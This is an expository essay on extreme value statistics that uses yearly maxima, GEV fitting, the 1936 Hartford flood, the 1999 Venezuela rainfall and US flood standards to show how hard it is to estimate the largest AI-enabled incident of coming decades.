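# Estimating the Largest AI-Enabled Incident of the Coming Decades from Yearly Maxima

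## How yearly maxima give a 50-year level

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values a process produces, such as the highest flood on a river, the strongest gust at an airport, or the costliest claim in an insurer's files. Civil engineers were among its first users, since a bridge or a sea wall has to withstand loads larger than any on record at the site. The standard procedure is to take the largest event of each year, fit a probability distribution to those yearly maxima, and use it to find the size that the maximum will exceed in only a small share of years. The 50-year level is the size that the maximum has a 2% chance of exceeding in any one year, and a "50-year flood" is a flood of that size.

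The same procedure could be used to estimate the size of the largest AI-enabled incident of the next few decades. An AI-enabled incident is a harmful event in which an AI system was a substantial cause or tool, and the data depend on how substantial that role must be. Someone with a list of the worst such incident in each past year could fit the same kind of curve to it and read off a level for 30 or 50 years ahead. There is little earlier work to draw on. De Carvalho and Richards (2026), in *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, trace both AI and extreme value theory back to roughly the 1920s and 1930s, and observe that the two fields have only now begun to be combined.

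It is not unusual to estimate a level for a period much longer than the record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, the main textbook on the subject, opens with a sea wall that has to hold for 100 years at a place with perhaps 10 years of tide readings. Coles concedes that extrapolating this far can look like a leap of faith, but argues that practical problems require it anyway and that a curve with some mathematical justification is better than one with none. This is a reason to prefer the method to cruder ones, but it doesn't show that the answer is close to the truth.

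### From a list of events to a fitted curve

The first step is to choose a measure, because every event needs a size on one fixed scale, such as feet of water, dollars lost or deaths. A gauge measures a river's height, but AI incidents have no equivalent, so somebody has to decide how to add up different kinds of harm. The forecasting post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* uses a rule from the prediction market Manifold, under which $1 billion of direct damage makes a disaster and each death counts as $10 million. Assigning a different dollar value to a death would reorder the list of events and could change which was the largest in a given year.

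The next step is to find the annual maximum, the largest event of the year on the chosen measure. For example, NOAA's *Connecticut River at Hartford*, the US weather agency's record of high flood crests, lists eight crests for 2011. The highest, 24.78 feet on August 31, is the annual maximum for that year. The analysis leaves out the other seven, even though the second-highest, at 21.55 feet, was higher than any crest listed from 2012 through 2022.

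The third step is to fit the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the annual maxima. Under this distribution, the probability that an annual maximum is no larger than z is

G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. The location μ sets roughly where an ordinary year's maximum falls, and the scale σ sets how widely the maxima spread. The shape parameter ξ sets the tail, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values dies away. When ξ is zero, the formula takes its limiting form, G(z) = exp{ −exp[−(z − μ)/σ] }.

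Suppose that n comparable, independent events happen in a year, and that each has probability F(z) of staying at or below z. The largest stays at or below z only if all of them do, which has probability F(z)^n. This would give the distribution of the yearly maximum if we knew F exactly, but nobody does, and raising an estimate of F to a large power magnifies its errors. With 10,000 events a year, F(z) = 0.9999 gives a 37% chance that no event in the year exceeds z, while F(z) = 0.99999 gives a 90% chance. Records of ordinary events are rarely good enough to tell these two values apart when z is so extreme.

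The extremal types theorem, which does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages, gets around this problem. Suppose we take the maximum of n independent draws from the same distribution F, then shift and rescale it as n grows so that it neither goes to infinity nor concentrates at a single point. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges, the limit is a GEV, whatever F is.

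The largest event in 50 years is also the largest of 50 yearly maxima. So if yearly maxima and 50-year maxima both follow the limiting shape, taking a maximum can change only its location and scale. The GEV distributions are the only ones with this property, which is why the limit must be one of them. The theorem describes a limit, but a real year contains a finite number of events, so the GEV is an approximation, and usually a poorer one when the year contains few events.

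### What the shape parameter does

The tail is one of three types, depending on ξ. If ξ is below zero (the Weibull type), the distribution has a finite upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is exactly zero (the Gumbel type), there is no upper limit, but the probability of very large values falls off exponentially. If ξ is above zero (the Fréchet type), the probability falls off only as a power of the size, so the tail is heavy. Katz, Parlange and Naveau (2002) point out in *Statistics of extremes in hydrology* that the usual summary statistics are not finite when the tail is heavy enough. The variance is infinite once ξ passes one half. At ξ of 1 or more the mean is infinite too, so the average of the annual maxima never converges, however long the record, because occasionally a single year outweighs all the earlier years combined.

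Financial losses tend to have heavy tails. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, describe 393 insurance claims from a multinational oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest made up 55%.

To get a return level, the size that an annual maximum exceeds with a stated yearly probability p, set G(z) equal to 1 − p and solve for z:

z_p = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

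With ξ at zero this becomes μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − p)]. The 50-year level is the case p = 0.02.

Suppose the location is 100 and the scale is 20, in any unit, and ξ is 0.2. For p = 0.02, −ln(0.98) is about 0.0202, and raising that to the power −0.2 gives about 2.18. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 20/0.2 and adding 100 gives a 50-year level of about 218. The table repeats this calculation for four values of ξ and adds two columns on the largest event in a whole 50-year period.

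| Shape ξ | Median annual maximum | 50-year level | Median of the largest event in 50 years | Level with a 10% chance of a larger event in 50 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 107 | 154 | 158 | 171 | 200 |
| 0 | 107 | 178 | 186 | 223 | none |
| 0.2 | 108 | 218 | 235 | 343 | none |
| 1 | 109 | 1,070 | 1,523 | 9,570 | none |

The median year is nearly the same in all four rows, so someone who had seen only a few ordinary years would have almost no way to tell which row they were in. But the 50-year levels differ by a factor of seven. With ξ at zero, doubling the return period from 50 to 100 years raises the level by about 14, and every later doubling adds about the same again. The level roughly doubles each time when ξ is 1.

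### Return levels, horizon maxima and upper bounds

Each year has a 2% chance of exceeding the 50-year level, whatever happened the year before. If the years are independent and alike, the chance that at least one of 50 years exceeds it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Across 30 years the chance is 45%. People easily mistake "50-year" for a waiting time and conclude that the level is good for about 50 years. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (Cheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites this misreading as an objection to the whole vocabulary of return levels.

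The horizon maximum is the largest event over a whole future period, such as the next 30 years. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the largest event in N years is no larger than z is G(z)^N. This distribution is another GEV with the same shape, location μ + σ(N^ξ − 1)/ξ and scale σN^ξ. In the example with ξ at 0.2, extending the period from one year to 50 raises the location from 100 to about 219 and the scale from 20 to about 44. The 50-year level of 218 is therefore an unremarkable value for the largest event of the next 50 years, close to the new distribution's location and a little below its median of 235.

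An engineer who will accept only a 10% chance of exceeding the design level in 50 years needs a yearly probability p for which (1 − p)^50 = 0.9. This makes p about 0.0021, which corresponds to roughly the 475-year level. Moving from the 50-year level to the 475-year level raises the estimate from 218 to 343 when ξ is 0.2, and from about 1,070 to about 9,570 when ξ is 1.

In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) called this quantity the design life level and defined it as an upper quantile of the distribution of the maximum over a structure's whole design life. TU Delft's teaching material for engineers, *Return Period & Design Life*, separately defines the probability of failure in one year, the return period, the design life, and the probability of failure during that life. The worst AI-enabled incident of the coming decades is likewise a maximum over a whole period, and the largest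 incident of the next 50 years will more likely than not exceed the 50-year level.

When the estimate of ξ is negative, the method appears to give a true upper bound, a size that no event can exceed. Flood records from the river at Hartford show how far to trust that bound. Smith and Weissman refit a series that the British meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson had analysed, the 92 annual maximum floods from 1843 to 1934. They estimate ξ at −0.26 with a standard error of 0.06, and conclude with high confidence that the distribution has a finite endpoint. They estimate this endpoint at 33.2 feet, which Jenkinson had called the "absolute maximum flood stage".

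The river reached 37.6 feet in March 1936 and 35.4 feet in September 1938, according to NOAA. The fitted curve gave both floods a probability of exactly zero. The US Geological Survey's *The floods of March 1936, part 1, New England rivers* (1937) reports that the 1936 flood was more than eight feet higher than any earlier flood in the 300 years since European settlement. It attributes the flooding across the region to two extraordinarily heavy rainstorms in close succession, which fell on a large snowpack in warm weather.

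The uncertainty around the 33.2 feet was large. The conventional 95% interval for the endpoint runs from 28.1 to 38.3 feet, and a Bayesian interval that Smith and Weissman also compute runs from 30.8 to 48.6 feet. Both contain 37.6, so a reader who saw the intervals would have had some warning that the single number did not provide. But the conventional interval begins below 29.3 feet, a height the river had already reached in 1854. The maximum possible flood cannot be lower than one that has already happened, so the approximation behind that interval was not fully reliable here.

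A firm upper bound on the size of an incident usually comes from outside the data. For example, an AI-enabled incident cannot kill more people than are alive. That bound does not depend on the yearly maxima, and it is too large to be useful for planning.

### What ten maxima can settle

The usual way to choose μ, σ and ξ is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of the three parameters, the GEV gives a probability density at each observed maximum. Multiply these densities together, and the product (the likelihood) measures how well that set accounts for the record as a whole. A computer then searches for the set with the highest likelihood. In practice it works with the logarithm, which for m annual maxima z_1, ..., z_m is

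ℓ(μ, σ, ξ) = −m ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln t_i − Σ t_i^(−1/ξ), where t_i = 1 + ξ(z_i − μ)/σ.

If any t_i is zero or negative, an observed event lies at or beyond the limit implied by the trial parameters, and the likelihood of those parameters is zero. A fitted endpoint must therefore lie above the largest event in the record, but the margin can be very small.

The log-likelihood also gives confidence intervals. The more steeply it falls on either side of its peak, the stronger the evidence against nearby values and the smaller the standard errors. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the errors are symmetrical. They are not symmetrical for high return levels, because a record contains much better evidence against low values than against high ones. The profile likelihood method avoids this assumption. For each trial value of the return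 level, we adjust the other parameters to make the log-likelihood as high as possible. The 95% interval contains every trial value for which this maximum is within about 1.92 of the overall peak.

Coles calculates both intervals for Port Pirie in South Australia, using 65 annual maximum sea levels from 1923 to 1987. The estimate of ξ is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.098, and the profile interval runs from −0.21 to 0.17, so 65 years of data can't determine which of the three types of tail applies. The estimated 100-year level is 4.69 metres. The symmetrical interval around it is 4.38 to 5.00 metres, and the profile interval is 4.50 to 5.27 metres, with most of its width above the estimate. Coles adds that even these intervals are best read as lower bounds on the real uncertainty, because they assume the model is correct.

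Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so the standard error of 0.098 for Port Pirie's shape parameter would rise to about 0.25 with ten years of data instead of 65. A shape estimate of zero would then have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even if the analyst knew that the location was exactly 100 and the scale exactly 20, the 50-year level could be anywhere from 134 to 341. The level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years could be anywhere from 138 to 931.

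Even this is optimistic, because the square-root rule comes from large-sample theory. According to Katz and colleagues, maximum likelihood can be extremely erratic in samples of 25 or fewer. They repeat an example by the hydrologists Martins and Stedinger, who drew 15 random values from a GEV with ξ at 0.2 and got an estimate of 2.48 for ξ. In the example above, changing ξ to 2.48 and keeping the same location and scale gives a 50-year level of about 129,000, when the correct value is 218.

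Statisticians have ways of preventing such results. One technique penalises estimates of ξ near 1 and rules out anything higher. Another, from Martins and Stedinger, puts a Bayesian prior on ξ that stops at one half. An older method, probability-weighted moments, works only where the mean is finite, so it also excludes ξ of 1 or more. All three perform better than plain maximum likelihood on short records because they assume a limit on ξ, and Katz and colleagues ask whether that assumption is justified. A finite mean seems a fairly safe assumption for river flows. For losses from a new technology, however, whether the mean is finite is close to the question we want to answer, and using a method that rules out an infinite mean provides no evidence against one.

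Estimates of ξ from long records can shift too. An early fit to the Potomac River's yearly peak flows from 1895 to 1986, a total of 92 maxima, gave ξ as about 0.42. Katz and colleagues get 0.19 from the record extended to 2000, which has 106 maxima.

### Using more than one event a year

Using only annual maxima discards useful data, such as the Hartford crest of 21.55 feet. Shorter blocks keep more of the record, and ten years give forty quarterly maxima. But the GEV approximation gets worse as each block contains fewer events, and the blocks may no longer be alike, since the largest storms of a summer quarter and a winter quarter can have quite different distributions. Coles describes the choice of block length as a trade-off between bias and variance. Yearly blocks are common because each one covers every season, and often because nobody kept anything except the yearly maximum. Cheng and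 colleagues use overlapping blocks instead, sliding a window along the record one observation at a time. This recovers much of the information, but the resulting maxima depend on one another, and getting reliable intervals from them takes a good deal of extra statistical work.

The main alternative is the threshold method, which hydrologists invented for this very reason. Choose a high threshold u and keep every event above it. Two distributions then describe the record. The number of such events in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The excess of each event over the threshold follows a generalized Pareto distribution, under which the probability of an excess larger than y is

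[1 + ξy/σ_u]^(−1/ξ).

The ξ here is the same as in the GEV. The largest event of the year is at most z if no event above the threshold exceeds z, which has probability exp{ −λ[1 + ξ(z − u)/σ_u]^(−1/ξ) }. This is again a GEV for the annual maximum, so an analyst can fit the curve to all events above the threshold and still calculate an ordinary 50-year level.

In the running example, where ξ is 0.2, a threshold of 80 lets through about three events a year, or about 30 in ten years. By the large-sample formulas in Smith and Weissman, the standard error of ξ falls from 0.25 with ten annual maxima to 0.22, which hardly justifies the extra work. A threshold of 60 lets through about 13 events a year, and the standard error falls to 0.11. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including events of moderate size. But the Pareto form, like the GEV, is a limit result that holds for *high* thresholds.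 The lower the threshold, the more the estimate of the extreme tail depends on events that are not extreme.

The method worked well for rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado. From 100 annual maxima of daily rainfall, Katz and colleagues estimate ξ at 0.174, with moderate evidence that it differs from zero (a p-value of 0.038). When they instead use every day with more than 0.40 inches of rain and allow for the seasons, the estimate barely changes, to 0.182, but the p-value falls close to zero. Whether ξ is positive or zero affects how rare the town's July 1997 flood appears, when the gauge recorded 4.63 inches in a day. Fitted to the years before the flood, the heavy-tailed curve makes that a 51-year event, while a Gumbel curve, with ξ fixed at zero, makes it a 562-year event.

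### What has to be true for any of this to work

The theorem concerns the largest of many comparable draws. A year of hourly tide readings provides thousands. If a year has only three serious incidents, the theorem gives no reason to expect the largest to follow a GEV distribution. It also assumes that all the events come from the same distribution. Weather already violates this assumption because it varies by season, and Coles admits that the formal justification fails there, although the GEV may still fit yearly maxima tolerably well.

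Events also have to be independent, or nearly so. Annual maxima can still follow a GEV when events close together in time are related, as when a high tide at noon makes a high tide at one o'clock likely. Clusters are a bigger problem for the threshold method, which would count one long storm as many events, so hydrologists routinely keep only the highest peak in each cluster. If a flaw in one widely used AI system caused hundreds of incidents in a week, those incidents would need similar treatment, and analysts would have to decide whether to add the losses together or keep only the largest.

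A series of annual maxima can omit a year's smaller events without harm, but it must include the largest one. The Fort Collins gauge stood outside the area where the most intense rain of July 1997 fell, so its 4.63 inches understates the storm's peak. Quiet years can also go missing. NOAA's list of crests has no entry for 2012, 2015, 2021 or 2022, presumably because the river stayed too low to qualify. Those years still had maxima, and leaving them out would make the river look more dangerous than it is. Katz and colleagues note that gaps pose no problem for maximum likelihood in principle, which is true if the gaps have nothing to do with the size of the events.

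The last assumption is stationarity, meaning that the probability distribution of the annual maxima does not change with time. Every calculation above relied on it. The 64% came from multiplying 0.98 by itself 50 times and subtracting the result from 1, which is valid only if the chance of staying below the level is 0.98 in each of the 50 years. Clarke (2002), in *Fitting and testing the significance of linear trends in Gumbel-distributed data*, notes that one widely used version of the standard procedures for estimating T-year events assumes stationarity, and that changes in land use or climate can violate this assumption.

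The statistician Emil Gumbel, after whom the ξ = 0 case is named, stated the condition in *The Return Period of Flood Flows* (1941). He required that the climate had not changed systematically, and the river basin had not changed in any important way, during the years of observation. He also required both to stay the same throughout "the period for which extrapolations are made", in a passage that Katz and colleagues reprint.

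An analyst can test the first half of that condition, at least roughly, by looking for a trend in the record, but no record can test the second half. At Port Pirie, Coles finds no strong sign of change in 65 years of sea levels, but still warns that the stability may not last. A phrase like "1000-year return level" is, in Coles's words, "only meaningful under the assumption of stability". A more careful wording is a level that has a low probability in a given year *under current conditions*.

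A measure in dollars can fail the condition even when the natural hazard doesn't change. Katz and colleagues fit a trend to the yearly cost of floods in the United States from 1932 to 1997, adjusted for inflation. Damage grew by about 2.8% a year, and the median rose from $0.64 billion to $3.82 billion. Pielke and Downton had earlier found that the rise was weaker when the same losses were divided by population, and disappeared when they were divided by national wealth. Losses grew largely because more people and property were in the path of floods. For AI-enabled incidents, the counterpart is exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as the number of deployed systems or the queries they handle. Gumbel's second requirement would mean that exposure had to stay at its current level for the next 30 years.

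## Venezuela, 1999: a rainfall the fitted model had all but ruled out

On 15 December 1999 the gauge at Maiquetía, the airport on the Caribbean coast north of Caracas, collected 410.4 mm of rain, almost three times as much as on any earlier day in its record. The US Geological Survey's *Natural hazards on alluvial fans* gives totals of 200 mm for 2 and 3 December and 911 mm for 14 to 16 December. Thousands of landslides came down the steep mountains behind the coast, and debris flows and flash floods swept through the towns below. The Survey estimates that 19,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, give an estimate of 30,000.

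Statisticians had annual maxima from the airport for 1951 to 1998, and daily readings from 1961. Forty-eight years of maxima is a long record for this method. According to *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005), series of only ten years are common and series of more than 50 are rare. The curve fitted to the maxima in *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall* (Hernández, Guenni and Sansó) suggests that the wettest day of a typical year at Maiquetía brought between 50 and 60 mm. The wettest day between 1961 and the disaster brought 140 mm, according to *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012).

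Earlier floods had hinted that heavier rain was possible. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) mentions reports from February 1951, when 282 mm fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days and a neighbouring mountain station recorded 529 mm. The airport's daily series starts ten years later, so it includes neither figure.

### Six return periods for one day

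After the disaster, the engineers González and Córdova fitted a Gumbel distribution, the GEV with ξ fixed at zero, to the annual maxima from before 1999. Under this model, rainfall like that of 15 December had a return period of about 17 million years. Coles and Pericchi then reanalysed the pre-1999 data, changing the model step by step. The table shows their results as Sisson and colleagues report them.

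| Model | Data | Treatment of the parameters | Return period of 410.4 mm (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Annual maxima | Maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel | Annual maxima | Bayesian average | 2,170,000 |
| GEV | Annual maxima | Maximum likelihood | 4,280 |
| GEV | Annual maxima | Bayesian average | 660 |
| Threshold model, one season | Daily rainfall | Bayesian average | 260 |
| Threshold model, two seasons | Daily rainfall | Bayesian average | 131 |

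The largest single improvement comes from estimating ξ from the data instead of fixing it at zero, as the Gumbel curve does. This shortens the return period by a factor of more than 4,000. According to *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010), none of the usual diagnostics had indicated that the Gumbel curve fitted the earlier record badly.

A rough calculation shows how a curve can fit 48 years of data well and still be so wrong about 410 mm. Hernández and colleagues estimate the location at about 49 mm and the scale at about 21.1 mm. Their data include 1999, so these values are only illustrative. The results below keep both values fixed and vary ξ.

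| Shape ξ | 50-year level (mm) | Return period of 410.4 mm (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 27,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 174 | 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 420 |

Raising ξ from 0 to 0.3 increases the 50-year level by a little more than half, but divides the return period of the 1999 day by about 65,000. A 48-year record contains only one or two values near the 50-year level, so it is little help in choosing between the rows. By the same square-root rule, the standard error of ξ from 48 maxima is about 0.11, so an estimate of 0.15 would have a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.37. In this illustration, 410 mm is a 220-year event at the upper end of that interval and impossible at the lower end, where it exceeds the distribution's upper limit.

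The Gumbel analysis leaves out this uncertainty because it never estimates ξ, so its confidence intervals allow only for errors in the location and scale. Sisson and colleagues attribute the habit of using the Gumbel distribution partly to history and partly to the fact that the maxima of many well-known distributions tend to the Gumbel form. The second reason is weaker than it seems, as a rainfall model by Hernández and colleagues shows. They model daily rainfall as a power of a hidden random variable, with dry days wherever the variable is negative. The annual maxima approach a Gumbel distribution if the variable is normal, but a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution if it follows Student's t distribution, which looks much like the normal but has heavier tails. The distribution chosen for ordinary days therefore determines the type of tail, though data from those days provide little evidence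 about it.

### Averaging over the possible curves

A return level from maximum likelihood rests on a single set of parameters. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameters is before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior distribution f. The predictive distribution of a future annual maximum Z averages the GEV over this posterior:

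P(Z ≤ z | data) = ∫ G(z; μ, σ, ξ) f(μ, σ, ξ | data) dμ dσ dξ

The predictive m-year return level is the value of z at which this probability equals 1 − 1/m.

Averaging the probabilities from several values of ξ usually gives a higher estimated risk of very large events than using the average ξ, because the heaviest tails contribute most of the total. Suppose the four values of ξ in the second table are equally likely. The yearly chances of exceeding 410.4 mm are then 1 in 27 million, 1 in 22,000, 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 420, and their average is about 1 in 1,300. A single curve with the average ξ of 0.15 gives only 1 in 4,800. Nearly four fifths of the averaged probability comes from the case where ξ is 0.3.

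Averaging had the same effect on the real data, shortening the GEV's return period from 4,280 years to 660. It also shortened the Gumbel's by a factor of eight, but that still left more than two million years, because averaging over the location and scale doesn't account for uncertainty about ξ, which the analyst has already fixed.

The 660-year figure is a predictive return period, which combines the variability of the rain with the analyst's uncertainty about its distribution. It is the right kind of number for choosing a design level now, but it does not estimate how often such days occur over the very long run. It also depends on the prior, especially when the record is short. Sisson and colleagues find that results are usually robust if the prior is reasonably flat, but a flat prior on ξ still gives some weight to very heavy tails, which most affect estimates far beyond the range of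 the data.

Sisson and colleagues also analysed 35 annual maxima from San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, where no exceptional rainfall had occurred, so they could not have chosen the site because of a disaster. They estimate the 100-year daily rainfall at 232 mm with a Gumbel curve and maximum likelihood, and at 416 mm with the Bayesian GEV. The Bayesian estimate of the 1,000-year level is well over a metre of rain in one day, more than twice the maximum likelihood estimate for the same GEV model. Hydrologists told them that such levels are physically unrealistic, and they concede that engineers often cannot afford to build for them. They tried cutting the distribution off at a fixed maximum, but recommend this only where the physical limit is known.

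### Daily readings and seasons

Coles and Pericchi next used more than one value a year by applying the threshold method to daily rainfall. With one distribution for the whole year, the predictive return period fell to 260 years. They then allowed two seasons with different tail parameters, estimating the seasons' start dates along with the other parameters. This lowered the return period to about 130 years, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of such a day at some point in 50 years.

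Separating the seasons matters because if one part of the year has a heavier tail, fitting a single curve to the whole year's rain makes that tail harder to see. Sisson and colleagues tested the choice of two seasons by letting the number vary. Before including 1999, they found a probability of 87% for two seasons, 12% for three and almost zero for one, and the return period barely changed. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson also tried rainfall totals over several days in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003), because heavy rain on successive days had made the disaster worse, and reached broadly similar conclusions.

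These models use only data from before the disaster, but the people who built them knew that the Gumbel curve had failed and in which direction. This does not make their changes wrong, and a careful analyst might have made most of them in 1998. But the final model's agreement with the disaster is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

Belzile and Davison's later analysis of the daily data up to November 1999 is less alarming. They use the 142 days with more than 27 mm of rain and estimate the median of the 50-year maximum at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. That interval describes uncertainty about the median, and half of all 50-year periods would have a maximum above the median. An engineer who took 247 mm as a worst case would have planned for far too little rain.

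When Sisson and colleagues add the 1999 rainfall to the data, the return period falls to 116 years in the one-season model and 70 years in the two-season model. These figures probably overstate the risk. Belzile and Davison point out that the record stops at the disaster, so treating its last and largest value as an ordinary observation biases the estimated risk upwards. After correcting for this, they find good evidence that the 1999 rainfall was larger than the median 50-year maximum. The event was therefore rare, but its return period was far shorter than 17 million years.

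### Clusters and mixtures

Süveges and Davison doubt that a better fit of the same kind of model solves the problem. Coles and Pericchi had set their threshold at about the 96th percentile of daily rainfall, and Süveges and Davison show that estimates of the tail are unstable at that threshold. They also object that the analysis does not account for clusters of extreme days.

Their own approach groups exceedances that are close together into clusters and tests whether the gaps between clusters follow the pattern that the theory predicts. For December to April, leaving out December 1999, the test favours the 97th and 99th percentiles about equally as thresholds. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the cluster peaks above each threshold. The lower threshold gives a ξ of 0.27 and a return period of about 600 years for 410.4 mm. The higher one gives a ξ of −0.03 and a return period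 of 30 million years. Neither fit looks poor on the standard plots.

Only the lower threshold makes the disaster believable, although in theory the higher one should give the more reliable tail. Chance may explain some of the gap, since each estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.14. Süveges and Davison suggest another explanation, that the rain comes from a mixture of processes, such as local convective storms, cold fronts and winds that push moist air up a mountainside. If a share p₁ of the observations comes from distribution F₁ and the remaining share p₂ from F₂, the whole record follows p₁F₁ + p₂F₂, and the two parts can have different tails. A common type with a light tail could supply most of the values around the 99th percentile, while a rarer type with a heavy tail usually brings moderate rain and occasionally an enormous amount.

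The heavy tail always dominates at high enough levels, so the extremal types theorem still holds, but the record may not reach those levels. Suppose the heavy-tailed type of storm occurs once in five years, and one in 50 of these storms brings more than 400 mm of rain. The yearly chance of such a storm is then 1 in 250. A 48-year record would contain about ten storms of the heavy-tailed type, with a roughly 80% chance that none exceeded 400 mm. Most of the annual maxima would come from the other type, so the fitted curve would mainly describe that type's tail.

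Sornette and Ouillon summarise a further study in which Süveges and Davison fitted a mixture model to whole clusters of rainy days. The model sorts the events since 1961 into three types. Two are concentrated on a single day and have finite upper limits. The third consists of longer wet spells with a heavy tail, and it includes December 1999. The cause may have been persistent winds off a warm sea meeting the coastal mountains. Sornette and Ouillon call such an event a "dragon-king", meaning an extreme that comes from a different mechanism than most of the smaller events. But Süveges and Davison fitted the model to data that included the disaster, so their study doesn't show that anyone could have identified the dangerous type beforehand.

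The two diagnoses overlap, since separate seasons are already a simple kind of mixture, but they differ on how far to trust the estimate of about 130 years. Coles and Pericchi attribute the failure mainly to unused data and ignored uncertainty, which a fuller analysis of the same record can fix. If Süveges and Davison are correct, the estimate depends partly on a low threshold that happened to reveal the heavy-tailed rain. Their comparison of thresholds is good evidence that the result is fragile, because the comparison used no data from the disaster. Averaging over the parameters of one GEV would not fix this, because the average leaves out the possibility that two processes produced the rain.

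None of these explanations requires the climate to have changed between 1951 and 1999. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson warn that it is "all too easy to blame global trends" when statistics fail to foresee a disaster. The variation they add is between seasons, and it repeats every year. Estimating the worst AI-enabled incident would therefore be difficult in the same way even if AI systems and their use did not change. For example, if the largest incident in each of the past ten years were a fraud, a curve fitted to those ten losses would describe the tail of fraud losses. It could fit them well and still give almost no probability to a very large loss from a rarer kind of incident that had so far caused only minor harm.

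## American flood and rainfall standards: what to do when conditions change

AI systems and their uses change quickly. Hydrologists have argued for decades about how to use yearly maxima when the process behind them is changing. In the United States, this argument affects the official flood and rainfall estimates that engineers use to size bridges, culverts and storm drains. Both sets of estimates were originally calculated on the assumption that the process stays the same over time, called stationarity. NOAA is now trying to remove that assumption from the rainfall estimates.

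### Two standards for a fixed climate

Federal agencies estimate design floods using a shared guideline, *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency, Bulletin 17C* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018). The best-known of these estimates is the 1% flood, or 100-year flood, which determines the high-risk zones on federal flood insurance maps.

The Bulletin works from annual maxima but doesn't use the GEV. An analyst takes the logarithm of each year's peak flow, then calculates the mean M, the standard deviation S and the skew of those logarithms. The flood with a yearly exceedance probability of p is then

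log Q_p = M + K_p S

where K_p comes from a distribution called the Pearson type III and depends on both p and the skew. Suppose M is 3 and S is 0.25 in base-10 logarithms, so that an ordinary year's peak is around 1,000 cubic feet per second. The 1% flood is then about 3,800 cubic feet per second if the skew is zero, 4,500 if it is 0.4 and 3,200 if it is −0.4. The skew has much the same role as ξ. A positive skew gives a heavy tail, and a negative one gives a finite upper limit. A single record estimates the skew poorly, so the Bulletin combines it with a regional value from many gauges, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

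The Bulletin also accepts evidence from before the gauge existed, such as a town's written account of a great flood or sediment that a flood left high above the river. This helps when the gauge record is short, but it relies more heavily on stationarity, because a flood from 800 years ago is evidence about next year's risk only if the river still behaves as it did then.

The Bulletin assumes stationarity, meaning that flood risk does not change with time. It allows an exception where the scientific evidence is good enough to quantify the effect of climate change. The analyst may then let the parameters vary with time, but the Bulletin does not prescribe a method, so the analyst has to document and justify one for each river.

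The rainfall standard, NOAA Atlas 14, gives the depth of rain that a storm of a certain duration will exceed with a stated yearly probability at any location it covers. Many engineering standards and floodplain regulations refer to it, according to NOAA. Its twelve volumes, published between 2004 and 2024, cover every state except Oregon and Washington (NOAA, *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report*, 2026). Ohio's estimates date from 2004. Atlas 14 assumes a stationary climate, which Hanrahan (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15*, identifies as a basic difference from its planned successor.

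NOAA tested this assumption in its *Precipitation-Frequency Atlas of the United States, Volume 8 Version 2.0* (2013), which covers eleven Midwestern and neighbouring states, by analysing trends in the annual maxima. But such an analysis depends on the quality of old records. While preparing a thirteenth volume, NOAA's staff found that the gauge at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, had collected 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, but the archive listed 1.10. Errors like this lower the estimated risk, and if they are more common in the early part of a record, they can also create a false rising trend.

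### The dispute over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) attacked the assumption of stationarity in a two-page *Science* article, *Stationarity Is Dead*. They acknowledged that dams, drainage and changes in land use had always disturbed rivers, and that the climate had always varied. Planners had been able to treat the climate's effect on rivers as small enough to ignore. The article argued that greenhouse warming had made this untenable, and that even aggressive cuts in emissions would not restore the old conditions, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans warm slowly. They wanted planners to replace stationarity as the default with probability models that change over time and draw on climate models' projections of river flow.

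The hydrologists Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari replied in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015) that stationarity is a property of a model, and that a river's record is neither stationary nor non-stationary in itself. A stationary model can also produce a great deal of change. The engineer Harold Edwin Hurst, who studied the Nile, found that wet years and dry years cluster over long periods far more than independent draws would. A model with this persistence can produce values that drift upwards for decades and then return, although its probability distribution never changes. Someone who saw only the rising part would probably call it a trend.

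Persistence also reduces how much we can learn from a record. Hydrologists measure it with the Hurst coefficient H, which is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence strengthens. In the standard model, n years of data determine the long-run average about as precisely as n^(2 − 2H) independent years would, so with H at 0.8, a 50-year record is equivalent to about five independent years. The US Geological Survey hydrologists Cohn and Lins showed in *Nature's style* (2005) that trend tests that ignore persistence greatly overstate the significance of trends in persistent data. Cohn later helped write Bulletin 17C.

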